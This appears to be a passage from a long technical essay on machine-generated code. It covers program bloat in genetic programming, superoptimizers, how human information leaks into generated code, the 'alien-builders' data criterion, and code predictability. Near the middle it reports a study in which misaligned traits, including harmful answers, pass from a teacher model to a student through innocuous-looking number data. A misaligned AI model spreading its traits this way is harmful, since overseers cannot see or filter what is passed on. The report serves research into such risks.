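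Some useless code can become useful again. If crossover replaces one y in the example with a different tree, the AND may sometimes output 1 and change the result. But in AND(AND(y, NOR(y, y)), z), no change to z can affect the output, because the other input is always 0. Langdon uses "intron" only for parts like z, and "constant" for a branch whose output never changes.

Large trees develop constants even without such a neat pair of opposites, because each function tends to lose some information about its inputs. Langdon measures what remains by the entropy of a branch's output over the 64 cases:

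S = −64 · (p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

where p is the share of cases in which the branch outputs 1, and q the share in which it outputs 0. A leaf is 1 in half the cases and has 64 bits. The AND of two different leaves is 1 in only a quarter of them and has 51.92 bits. After enough levels the entropy can reach zero, and the branch is then a constant. Everything below it is inert.

### Long runs

Langdon evolved populations of 500 program trees until one tree reached a million nodes. In one run, generation 312 was the first in which all 500 trees solved the problem, but the trees kept growing. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected the output. A typical tree in generation 500 had 16,831 nodes, of which 141 affected the output. By generation 4,000, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the code that affected the output in every tree lay within the same 721 nodes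 near the root, about 0.2% of the size of the largest tree.

Even the effective code was much larger than it needed to be, since 25 nodes are enough. It was also nearly the same in every tree, with almost the whole population sharing 82 effective nodes, and it changed little over thousands of generations. A corpus of all 500 trees would therefore contain roughly one program repeated 500 times, surrounded by different inert code. Separate runs produced different effective code, so many short runs would give more variety than one long one.

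Langdon also proposed a limit on tree growth. Trees keep growing only while crossover sometimes damages one, because otherwise they all have the same fitness and selection has no differences to act on. If a tree has N nodes and an effective core of c nodes, a random cut hits the core with probability c/N. In a population of P trees, about P · c/N cuts hit a core per generation, which is less than one when N exceeds P · c. For 500 trees with an average core of 497 nodes, the limit is about 250,000 nodes.

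To test this, Langdon ran ten populations of 50 trees for 100,000 generations without a size limit, expecting growth to stop at around 25,000 nodes. The median of the average tree size was reasonably close, at 42,507 nodes, but the largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes before the populations shrank again. Only two of the ten runs solved the multiplexer, since such small populations usually got stuck.

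Later, in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved trees for up to a million generations to match a polynomial, and some grew to almost 400 million instructions. Other systems use linear programs, which are lists of instructions like those a superoptimizer produces. In *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2025) and *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026), such programs reached 4 million instructions in 100,000 generations. They had to predict a chaotic series of numbers, which no program can do perfectly, and they typically still improved hundreds of times in the later stages of the runs. By contrast, long runs on the multiplexer produced only more inert code because that problem was already solved.

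### Why the programs grow

Researchers broadly agree that bloat depends on selection. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, review work from the 1990s in which trees grew faster under stronger selection and did not bloat when fitness was ignored. Researchers disagree about how selection for fitness causes this growth.

One explanation, which goes back to Andrew Singleton, is that introns protect useful code. Crossover cuts at a random place, so the more inert code a program has, the less likely a cut is to hit something important. Programs with many introns therefore have more children that work. The multiplexer runs show this protection. Once every tree had solved the problem, about 498 of the 500 crossovers in each generation changed only code below a constant, and on average 0.4% of these (1.9 per generation) produced a child worse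 than its parents. Of the other two crossovers, an average of 40% (0.8 per generation) did.

But useful protection could be a result of growth rather than its cause. In *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (2000), Luke prevented one kind of intron from spreading, and the trees grew even faster. In *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (2003), Luke proposed that growth depends on how far from the root a change occurs. A change deep in the tree removes only a small branch and is less likely to do harm. Surviving children therefore tend to have lost little code, while the branch they received in exchange may be any size. An experiment Langdon reported in 1999 fits this account. It used a "size fair" crossover, which matches the size of the inserted branch to that of the removed one, and this greatly reduced growth without making the search less successful.

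A second explanation is that long versions of a good program outnumber short ones. In a linear program with eight registers, one of which holds the output, an instruction added at the end has no effect if it writes to any of the other seven. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) counts such possibilities for every position in a program. If there are 34,816 legal instructions, as in one system that Langdon and Banzhaf have used, 30,464 of them can follow the last useful instruction without changing the result. Every program then has at least that many equivalents one instruction longer, and over 900 million two instructions longer. When a search can no longer find anything better and drifts among equally good programs, most of the programs it reaches will be long.

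The large number of long equivalent programs does not by itself make a search bloat. Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, built a system without crossover. It keeps weights for the rules of a grammar and writes each generation of programs from scratch by choosing rules according to their weights. It then raises the weights of rules used in the two best programs and lowers those of rules used in the two worst. Long equivalents are just as numerous in this system, but its average program stayed almost the same size, while the programs of an ordinary system grew exponentially. The better version of the system found the exact target physical law in 5 of 20 runs. Introns are apparently not necessary for evolving a good program, at least without crossover.

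The third explanation is that crossover produces many small programs and selection then removes them. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, showed that crossover without selection drives a population towards a fixed distribution of sizes. If every function takes a inputs, the probability that a tree contains n functions is

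Pr(n) = (1 − a·p) · C(an + 1, n) · (1 − p)^((a − 1)n + 1) · pⁿ

where C(an + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from an + 1, and the constant p depends on the average size. For functions with two inputs and p = 0.4, the average tree has 14 functions, but the most common tree is a single leaf, with a probability of 12%. About 38% of the trees have fewer than five functions. None of these can solve the multiplexer, because a tree with four functions has only five leaves and can't even read all six inputs. Selection removes many of the small trees, so the average parent is larger than the average tree. Crossover then spreads the sizes out again around this higher average, and the cycle repeats.

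The multiplexer runs also support this explanation. In one run, Langdon examined 6,695 children that were worse than both parents. In 90% of cases, the parent that supplied the root was smaller than average, and the child was usually close to that parent in size. Removing these children was enough to keep the population growing over thousands of generations. The actual distribution of sizes differed somewhat from the formula, which assumes no selection.

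The first and third explanations may partly describe the same events. Small trees that solve the multiplexer have less inert code around their effective core, so crossover damages their children more often. Selection then removes these damaged children, which are also small. Luke's experiment is evidence against introns as the driving force, but not against this combination. Mutation may have a similar effect. Banzhaf and Bakurov expected more bloat with frequent crossover, but their trees grew larger when 80% of changes were mutations. They attribute this to mutation being more destructive on their problems.

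### Removing the inert code

Ratle and Sebag report an earlier finding that deleting introns in every generation significantly worsens the results of ordinary genetic programming, supposedly because crossover then alters useful code more often. Introns may also supply raw material for later changes. It is therefore safer to simplify the programs only after the search finishes.

Banzhaf and Bakurov developed a general way to do this. Their method runs a tree on its training data and records the output of every branch. If two branches give the same outputs, it replaces the larger with the smaller, starting with the largest branch that has a smaller equivalent. It doesn't need rules of algebra to find that X + X + X can replace 3 · X, or the reverse, because it only compares outputs. Given OR(x, AND(y, NOR(y, y))), it would replace the whole expression with x in one step, since both give the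 same outputs.

They tested the method on five real data sets, such as measurements of the strength of concrete, with populations of 100 trees and 100 generations. Exact simplification made the trees two to three times smaller on average. Approximate simplification, which also merges branches with similar outputs, made them 10 to 20 times smaller but changed what they computed. In one example, it reduced the best tree to a single node of little use for prediction. The paper's reported reduction of "up to 20 folds" therefore applies only to approximate simplification.

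A factor of two or three is tiny compared with some of the multiplexer trees, where 99.8% of the code was inert. Two likely reasons are that those runs lasted thousands of generations and that Boolean functions produce constants very easily. The simplified trees also began to grow after some generations, so the method could not remove all of the growth. Two branches that agree on the training data may also differ on other inputs, the same problem that Massalin's tests had. This can't happen for the multiplexer, because the 64 test cases cover every possible input.

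Simplification also shows how little variety a population contains. After 40 to 50 generations, the population's 100 trees reduced to only 15 to 25 different approximate programs.

Other methods limit growth during the search. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* describes a form of genetic programming in which every program has a fixed maximum length. Many systems instead subtract a size penalty from each program's fitness. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such penalties when programs are fitted to data. Allowing larger trees gives the search more trees to choose from, which raises the risk of picking one that fits the training data by chance.

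### Repeated patterns

Evolved programs are not random text, even in the parts that have no effect. In *Repeated Sequences in Linear Genetic Programming Genomes* (2005), Langdon and Banzhaf looked for instruction sequences that repeat within a program, using two very different systems. One evolved programs of up to 500 simple arithmetic instructions to predict a chaotic series from eight earlier values. The other evolved Intel machine code to predict whether an animal protein belongs in the cell nucleus, based on the protein's composition, and was right about 80% of the time.

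Nearly all the best programs contained repeated sequences of instructions. In one set of ten runs on the chaotic series, the longest repeated sequence had between 12 and 62 instructions. In 19 of the 20 protein runs, it had between 6 and 64. Long repeats often contained shorter ones that also appeared elsewhere. The initial random programs in the runs on the chaotic series had no repeated sequences, and long repeats are extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

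Crossover is the likely cause of the repeats, since it copies code from one program into another that may already contain the same code. Langdon and Banzhaf tested this by inserting random instructions instead of copied ones, and found no repeats in the resulting programs. But those programs had at most 76 instructions, so their short length might also explain the lack of repeats. They stayed short because about 21 random instructions can overwrite all eight registers and destroy the program's input. The inserted piece is on average a quarter as long as the program it comes from, so the limit on program length is around 84 instructions.

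Most of the repeated code does nothing, although the repeats look a little like the reuse of a function in human-written code. In one program for the series, only 63 instructions could affect the result, and they used two of the eight input values. In three runs, the best program had a single effective instruction. Whether an instruction was effective had no obvious connection with how often it was repeated. From about generation 150, gzip could compress the programs by finding patterns in them. A model could therefore learn to predict much of this code by recognizing copies, without learning what any of it computes.

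*Going Back to our Roots* (Timmis, Amos and colleagues, 2005) reports that researchers have since found similar patterns in other forms of genetic programming. It also estimates the complexity of useful programs of the time at about 50 to 250 lines of code. Longer programs needed modules that people had built into the search, such as automatically defined functions, which evolve alongside the main program.

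### Measuring an evolved style

*In search of an evolutionary coding style* (Lundh, 2001) proposes a way to test whether evolution has its own coding style, as a programmer does. The test uses Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. A program that performs logical operations on its input gets more time and so leaves more copies. Chris Adami, one of Avida's developers, had said in a talk that its evolved programs become almost unreadable and use everything at least twice.

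Lundh defines style as whatever differs between programs that compute the same function. The method applies a list of measures to a group of evolved programs and a comparison group, and scales every result to between 0 and 1. For each measure, it adds up the differences between the two groups. The resulting list of numbers, scaled to a standard length, is the "fingerprint" of the evolved style. Similar fingerprints from evolved programs for many different functions would be evidence of a common style.

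The trial used measures that Maurice Halstead introduced in 1977, which depend only on counting operators (such as instructions) and operands (the things they act on). One program, born after 19,441 generations, had 19 distinct operators and 3 distinct operands, which it used 153 and 31 times. Its measures were:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | n = 19 + 3 | 22 |
| Length | N = 153 + 31 | 184 |
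| Difficulty | D = (19 / 2) · (31 / 3) | 98.2 |
| Volume | V = N · log₂ n | 820.5 |
| Effort | E = D · V | 80,549 |

Lundh compared the evolved program with two others for the same function, one with a loop for every logical task and one whose only loop copies the program. Nobody had written these two programs, so Lundh's software estimated their measures from a fixed recipe that builds every logical operation out of NANDs. They resembled each other more than either resembled the evolved program. Lundh acknowledged that comparing one evolved program with two artificial ones provides almost no evidence about evolved code in general.

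The scaling is also a problem. Lundh converts a value x to x / (1 + x), which brings all large values very close to 1. Doubling the vocabulary from 22 to 44 changes its scaled value by about 0.02, but doubling the effort changes its scaled value by less than 0.00001. Large differences in effort between programs therefore barely affect the fingerprint. Lundh also suggested measures of reuse, of redundancy and of how easily a program breaks when a part is missing. These are closer to what Adami described, but the trial didn't include them.

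### Making evolved programs readable

Researchers who want to use evolved programs in ordinary software try to make them look more like human-written code. In 2019, Dominik Sobania and Franz Rothlauf proposed perplexity pressure, a method that uses a language model of human-written code to judge the programs in the population. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so it is low when the model predicts a program well. Selection favours programs with low perplexity, which moves the population towards the structures that programmers use. The schedule of the 2026 Evo* conference lists a talk by Berfin Sakallioglu on making evolved programs easier to interpret by using a language model to search for better versions of them.

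Either method would defeat the purpose of a corpus without human structure, because the language model was trained on human writing and its preferences between programs would carry some of those human patterns into the corpus. The same applies to systems that use a language model to mutate programs. Size penalties and simplification by comparing outputs need no human-written code. They can make an evolved program short enough for a person to work through, but its variables are still called D0 to D5, and nothing in it indicates that two of them are an address.

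## How information about people still enters machine-generated code

A superoptimizer or an evolving population never reads a comment or meets a user. But people decide what it searches for, in which language, from which starting point and by what measure of success. Call these decisions together the setup. If the resulting code depends only on the setup and on random numbers, it can't contain more information about people than the setup does:

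I(people; code) ≤ I(people; setup) ≤ size of the setup in bits

Here I is mutual information. The first step is the data processing inequality. The second holds because a file of n bits can't convey more than n bits about anything. A setup of 1,000 bytes can therefore reveal at most 8,000 bits about people, however many programs the search produces. A setup that includes the code of a cryptography library can reveal far more. The limit doesn't measure danger, since one bit about whether anyone checks the output could matter more than thousands about a processor.

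### The choice of tasks

Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the motives behind them. A transit system is an obvious case, because people will ride it. But abstract puzzles also contain information about their designers, especially if the designers have tuned them to resemble problems that people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant cite work by Rohin Shah and colleagues on inferring preferences from the state of the world. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it.

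The tasks in the superoptimizer literature reveal quite a lot about people. Massalin's longest program converts decimal numbers to binary, which is useful only to someone who counts in tens. The gzip loop that Minotaur improved compares characters with a full stop, so it contains the character code for a full stop in human text files. STOKE's main example comes from cryptography, which suggests that computer users have information they want to keep secret. Genetic programming has the same problem when its tasks come from real data, such as the composition of animal proteins or the strength of concrete.

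One way to close this channel is to use every task of a given kind, so that nobody has to choose among them. There are only 256 functions from three binary inputs to one binary output, so a search could find the shortest program for each. With six inputs there are 2⁶⁴ functions, about 18 billion billion, so someone has to take a sample. A random sample reveals nothing about people, but almost none of the functions in it have a short program. Fewer than 2⁵⁰ programs are shorter than 50 bits, so fewer than one in 16,000 of the six-input functions can have a program that short. Generating a short random program and using whatever it computes as the specification guarantees that a short program exists.

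### The instruction set

Processor designers add instructions for work that their customers do often. Intel's current instruction set includes an instruction that performs one round of AES encryption. Another adds up the differences between two rows of bytes, which video compression uses to find what has moved between frames. Even the Motorola 68020 that Massalin used could add numbers stored as decimal digits. A model trained on code for these processors could learn which operations are common and, from that, something about what people do with computers.

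Massalin limited the search to 10 to 15 instructions, mainly for speed, and this also removes most of the specialized ones. A minimal language goes much further. Combinatory logic, for example, has only two symbols, S and K, and two rules:

```
K x y    becomes  x
S x y z  becomes  x z (y z)
```

The program S K K returns its input unchanged, since S K K x becomes K x (K x), which becomes x. Longer combinations of the two symbols can compute anything a computer can. People invented this language too, but its definition fits on two lines, so it can't reveal much about them. However, its programs look nothing like a real processor's instructions, and a model that has learned to write them can't directly improve code for a processor.

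### The starting program and the test inputs

Souper, Minotaur and the second phase of STOKE improve code that a compiler has produced from human-written code. The compiler removes the names but keeps the constants, the algorithm and the arrangement of data in memory. Compiled code for count_active_users still steps through a list of records, reads a number at a fixed position in each, and compares it with a limit. Someone chose which fields the records contain and in what order. Small improvements rarely lead STOKE to a different algorithm, so most of this information survives the search. STOKE's first phase starts from random instructions and takes only the specification from the original. Genetic programming also normally starts from random programs, so it inherits such choices only if someone adds a human-written program to the first generation.

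Test inputs reveal less about people. Massalin's first test input for signum was −1000, a round number in the decimal system people use. Whether such choices affect the code depends on how the tool searches and whether it proves candidates correct. If the tool tries programs in a fixed order and a solver checks every candidate that passes, the tests affect how quickly it rejects wrong programs but not which program it finally accepts. In a random search, they can also affect which of several correct programs the tool finds. In genetic programming without a proof, the tests are the specification, so a program evolved to predict the strength of concrete may contain constants that fit the particular measurements used to evolve it.

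If every possible input is tested, as Langdon did with the 64 cases of the multiplexer, no one has to choose test inputs. When there are too many to test them all, random inputs or a solver's counterexamples can replace the ones people would pick.

### Measures of success and selection by people

STOKE's cost function uses a table of typical instruction delays for a particular commercial processor. Its designers also decided how heavily to penalize errors and how much credit to give for a correct value in the wrong register. Selecting the shortest correct program needs only one rule and no table. Scoring programs by human approval would add the most information about people, because every score would contain a person's judgement.

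People can also introduce their judgement after the search, by choosing which results to keep. How much information enters a corpus this way depends on how often they choose and from how many options. Choosing one option out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits:

| What a person does | Most information it can convey |
|---|---|
| Picks the best of 10 evolutionary runs | 3.3 bits |
| Picks the best of 64 training settings | 6 bits |
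| Repeats that choice for 100 design decisions | 600 bits |
| Keeps or deletes each of a million programs | 1,000,000 bits |

Reading through a corpus and deleting whatever looks broken could convey much more information about people than choosing a learning rate does. A fixed rule, such as deleting every program that doesn't finish within 10,000 steps, conveys only the information in the rule itself.

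Information about people can also enter through the choice of training settings, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't change any program in the corpus. Suppose a team trains 64 models on machine-generated code, each with different settings, and keeps the one that best predicts English. Choosing one of 64 models adds at most six bits of information, which is too little to teach the model any English but enough to favor a model that happens to suit human language. The team could then mistake that model's advantage for something that machine-generated code teaches by itself. Choosing the settings by performance on unseen machine-generated programs would avoid this problem.

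### The alien-builders criterion

In *Side-channels*, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposes a strict test for training data. An input passes only if alien builders would have been equally likely to give it to their own AI. Dalrymple imagines these builders as "octopus minds made of organosilicon", living in a universe whose atoms follow the Bohr model, an early and now superseded theory in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. An AI trained only on such inputs could not learn particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry.

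The reasoning is a simple case of Bayes' rule. When a learner sees an input x, the odds it should give to being in the human world rather than the alien one change by the factor

P(x | human world) / P(x | alien world)

If the two probabilities are equal, the factor is 1 and the learner has found out nothing, however intelligent it is. Dalrymple argues that people need not assume a superintelligent system could deduce any given physical fact by pure thought.

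The argument also requires that no information enter the system except through its inputs. Dalrymple would therefore deny the system access to clocks, networks and other sources of unpredictable behavior. If a computer correctly runs a deterministic calculation, the result can't depend on the room the computer is in. A superoptimizer that timed its candidates on a real machine would break this rule, because heat and other running programs affect the timings. STOKE's predicted running times do not have this problem.

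Readers of the post objected that hardware is never perfectly deterministic, since cosmic rays, for example, can change bits in memory. Dalrymple replied that large computing clusters have 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours, and that training the language model GPT-3 took an estimated one to three million device-hours. Even at the high end of both ranges, the expected number of faults for the whole training run is 0.06, and the few bits that did get through would be close to random. Another reader worried less about memory faults than about unknown processor flaws, which might give a program some improvised way to measure time.

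A different objection, more relevant to code, is that arithmetic can reveal what machine the builders use. The size at which integers overflow indicates whether the processor is 32-bit or 64-bit. If eight processor cores each add up part of a list of fractions, the rounding errors in the total can show how they divided the work. The discussion then turned to whether aliens would build similar computers. On one side, a commenter argued that binary numbers are probably common among aliens too, because human manufacturers all moved to them from earlier decimal designs. The commenter also expected at least 10% of alien computers to have subnormals, a special way of storing fractions very close to zero. At exactly 10%, seeing subnormals would rule out nine in ten alien computers, which is 3.3 bits of information. The other side replied that every such detail adds a few bits, and that nobody knows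 how many an AI would need.

Dalrymple's model case is an AI that learns Go by playing against itself. Even this case fails the criterion if it is taken literally, because aliens would be unlikely to invent Go with the same rules and a 19-by-19 board. But the rules are short, so they can reveal only a little about people. The criterion is more useful as a matter of degree, and the table applies it that way to three sources of code.

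| | Superoptimizer applied to compiled library code | Population evolved on the multiplexer | Random programs made of S and K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | cryptography, compression, text | one small circuit | none |
| Language | a commercial processor's instructions | AND, OR, NAND, NOR | two rules |
| Starting point | compiled human-written code | random trees | none |
| Test inputs | chosen or random, sometimes followed by a proof | all 64 cases | none |
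| Measure of success | size or speed on that processor | number of correct answers | none, apart from limits on length and running time |
| As likely in the alien world? | no | nearly | very nearly |

The search method matters less than what people feed into it. A population evolved on protein measurements would fail the test badly, since the aliens' chemistry would presumably not have those proteins. A superoptimizer with a dozen simple instructions and randomly generated specifications would do about as well as the multiplexer population.

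Data that more strictly excludes information about people is also less useful for practical work. Dalrymple suggests a simulator of Newtonian physics, filled with randomly shaped solid objects, as a riskier source that would be more useful for engineering. Code for real processors involves a similar tradeoff, because an AI meant to make a particular company's chip run faster has to know that chip's instructions, which would not be the same in an alien world.

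### Code written by a language model

When a language model writes or mutates the programs, the limit on what the code can reveal is no longer useful, because the setup now includes the model, whose billions of parameters come from training on human text. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an evolutionary search that uses language models in this way. People supply a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini language models propose changes based on earlier programs and their scores, and the system keeps promising versions for further rounds. Selection works much as in genetic programming, but the changes come from models trained on a great deal of human-written code. The names and comments they write don't affect the score, so selection doesn't favor removing them.

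Stripping the names and comments afterwards would still leave the algorithms and the division into functions, and might also leave hidden signals. Alex Cloud and colleagues studied distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's output. In an experiment summarized in Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to have a favorite animal or tree, then had it produce data made up only of numbers. A student trained on these numbers named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also appeared when the training data was code instead of numbers.

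The same thing happened with more serious traits. Students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, which gave malicious-seeming answers, produced harmful answers themselves. The researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* quotes Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who suspected that the filter had missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that produced the numbers could do no better than chance at identifying which ones were associated with a trait.

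The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are versions of the same model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with the same internal numbers, and giving the teacher its trait changes these by a small amount d, a list with one entry for each number. Let the table J describe how strongly each internal number affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. One small step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student by

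s = a · Jᵀ · J · d

where a is a small positive constant and Jᵀ is the table J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, multiply the two changes entry by entry and add up the results:

d · s = a · |J · d|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so whatever the training data is about, the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves closer. A student that started from different numbers has a different table, and its step has no fixed relation to d.

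On present evidence, this effect should therefore pose little risk to a developer who trains a new model from random starting weights on code from GPT-4.1. However, Cloud and colleagues tested only simple traits, and the mechanism is still unclear, according to Nature Asia. The new model could still learn about people in the ordinary way, from whatever human patterns the code contains. A conventional superoptimizer has no neural network, so it has no starting weights in common with a student model. A small language model trained only on machine-generated code and then used to mutate programs would not pass on human patterns in the ordinary way either, because it would have no human text to draw on.

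### A proof of 17 million lines

Even very long and unreadable code can carry human influence. An example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found the proof with the company's language model, Claude, and released it in November 2026. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, it has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

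Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis looks like an extreme example of machine-generated code by most of the signs that distinguish such code. Maier reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments. A version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end when Alpöge released it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft that still relied on thirteen hypotheses without proving them outright.

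The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis rests on a large body of human work. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct and that the only library it directly depends on is Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared the 8,322 Mathlib files the proof uses with the official copies and found them identical. The theorem's statement also comes from Mathlib. It says that if the function `riemannZeta` is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added this statement and much of the surrounding theory to the library.

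The argument also uses human mathematics. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces part of it to established tools of number theory, including theta lifts, Galois representations and a type of bound named after Kenkichi Iwasawa. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

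Some of this information is visible in the names alone. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* trained a classifier to predict each file's field of mathematics from the Mathlib and project names in the file. Its predictions matched a language model's reading of the file about half the time. Another reader matched steps in Alpöge's announcement to parts of the code by searching for names and reading some of the files. Some of those matches are weak.

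Most of the original's length was unnecessary. On November 25, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also made an edition of about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein confirmed that the short edition proves the same five theorems. The original's extra 17 million lines therefore don't show that it had less human content.

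Lean checks only the logic, so the proof would still be valid if almost every name in it were replaced with an arbitrary one. Training data made this way would no longer contain the names of Riemann or Dirichlet, but it would still contain the definitions that human mathematicians chose and the order in which they built them up. Alien mathematicians might well study prime numbers, but they would be very unlikely to make the same choices throughout the 8,322 files.

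## How much a model can learn from optimal code and from bloated code

Removing human influence from a corpus is worthwhile only if a model can still learn from it. Researchers have measured the predictability of human-written code since 2012, and their measurements provide a baseline.

### Human-written code

These measurements give next-token loss in bits, so a token predicted with a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, used n-gram models, which predict a token by counting what followed the same few tokens in the training text. They removed the comments from ten Java projects, trained a model on 90% of each project and tested it on the rest. With more context, the loss on English fell from about 10 bits per token to just under 8. On Java it settled between 3 and 4 bits, and in some cases fell below 2. A loss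 of 3.5 bits is like choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that modern language models across a broad range of sizes also have a lower loss on code than on natural language.

Java's strict grammar explains only part of why it is more predictable than English. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on another, the loss was always higher than on the first project, so the model had learned vocabulary and patterns specific to that project. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* compared Java with English twice, first as plain text and then with the grammatical structure supplied to the model. Supplying the structure shrank the gap between the languages from about 3.4 bits to 0.9. It also made 23.4% of the Java tokens completely predictable, mostly brackets and dots, compared with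 about 5% of the English ones.

In a second test in the same study, however, the researchers removed keywords, operators and punctuation from Java, and words such as prepositions and articles from English, and the gap grew from 4.3 bits to 6.6. But Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, found that code without its syntax tokens was only slightly more predictable than English, and that technical discussions on Stack Overflow were about as repetitive as code. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, attribute the disagreement to different ways of removing syntax, so estimates of how much of the gap comes from grammar depend on the method.

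Changes that don't affect what a program does are better evidence of habit. A computer treats i + 1 and 1 + i the same, but programmers nearly always write the first. Casalnuovo and colleagues swapped the operands in 20,829 additions and multiplications from Java code that their model had not been trained on. This typically raised the loss by 0.75 bits per token, or by about 3 bits for a model that also tracked patterns in nearby code. Exchanging variable names within a function raised the loss by about 0.7 bits if the variables had the same type and 1.7 if they did not. When 60 people chose between such versions of a line, they picked the one with the lower loss under the model 62% of the time.

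A search program can also produce predictable patterns. An exhaustive superoptimizer always writes whichever of a + b and b + a it tries first, so its code would be more consistent than a programmer's, although a model learns nothing about arithmetic from this consistency. A random search like STOKE's favors neither version, and each such choice adds one bit of loss that no amount of training can remove. These are inferences, and no comparable loss figures seem to exist for superoptimized code. For evolved code, the closest result is Langdon and Banzhaf's finding that gzip can compress it.

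### Why a shortest program resists compression

There is a theoretical reason to expect optimal code to be hard to predict. Let p be the shortest program for some task, in a language that can express any computation. Suppose that someone finds a shorter description q, along with a decompressor that turns q back into p. Putting the decompressor, q and a command to run the result into one file gives another program for the same task. This program can't be shorter than p, because p is the shortest. If c is the combined length of the decompressor and the command, then

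|p| ≤ |q| + c, and therefore |q| ≥ |p| − c

Because c does not depend on p, a given decompressor can save at most c bits on any shortest program, however long it is.

The same limit applies to prediction. Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it. The model then serves as the decompressor, so its total loss on p can't be much less than |p| − c. If a shortest program is a million bits long and the model takes up 100,000, the model's total loss on the program must be at least about 900,000 bits.

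However, this limit hardly matters for actual superoptimized code, because the programs are so short. Massalin's four instructions for signum take up 64 bits, and a dozen such instructions take up only 192. A useful decompressor is much longer than that, and a neural network may take up billions of bits. When c is larger than |p|, a model could predict the whole program with zero loss under the formula.

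The proof also assumes that p is the shortest of all possible programs, including those that contain a decompressor. Massalin's tool searched only short programs, and its results can contain repetition, such as the three identical subtractions in the decimal converter. Code optimized for speed can be even more repetitive. For example, a loop that adds up eight numbers may run faster as eight separate additions, because the processor no longer has to count and jump.

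Finally, the proof allows a saving of up to c bits on every program, and a model needs to learn a regularity only once to use it across the whole corpus. Such regularities include idioms, like the one that extracts a number's sign, and the patterns that shortest programs avoid. Specifying one of all 162 billion of Bansal and Aiken's three-instruction sequences takes 37.2 bits. Pruning and ignoring register names leaves 3.1 billion, which reduces this to 31.5 bits. If a corpus always used register names in the same order, a model that learned these rules could save almost 6 bits on each such program.

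### A huge corpus with a short description

A corpus of shortest programs can have a far shorter description than its individual programs suggest. One such description is "For every function of n binary inputs, in numerical order, print the first shortest program that computes it." Including the search program that carries it out, this description might take a few thousand bits. Going from three inputs to six adds billions of billions of functions but changes only one number in the description.

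This is consistent with the incompressibility proof. Describing a single program this way takes both the search program and the function's number, which together may be longer than the program itself. A description of the whole corpus has to include the search program only once.

A learner with unlimited computing power could predict every token from the short description, but only by running the search. A language model can't run that search because it spends a roughly fixed amount of computation on each token. Some of the code will therefore look random to a learner with limited computing power, even though a short program determines all of it.

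*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same puzzle for AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit in a small program, so by the usual measures of information the trained model contains almost nothing more than that program. Yet it holds megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a measure of how much can be learned from data has to account for the learner's computing power.

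### Epiplexity

Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. For data X and a time limit T, consider every probabilistic model P that can run within T. Let P* be the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model in bits, and the second is its expected total loss on the data. A longer model is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by more than its extra length. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

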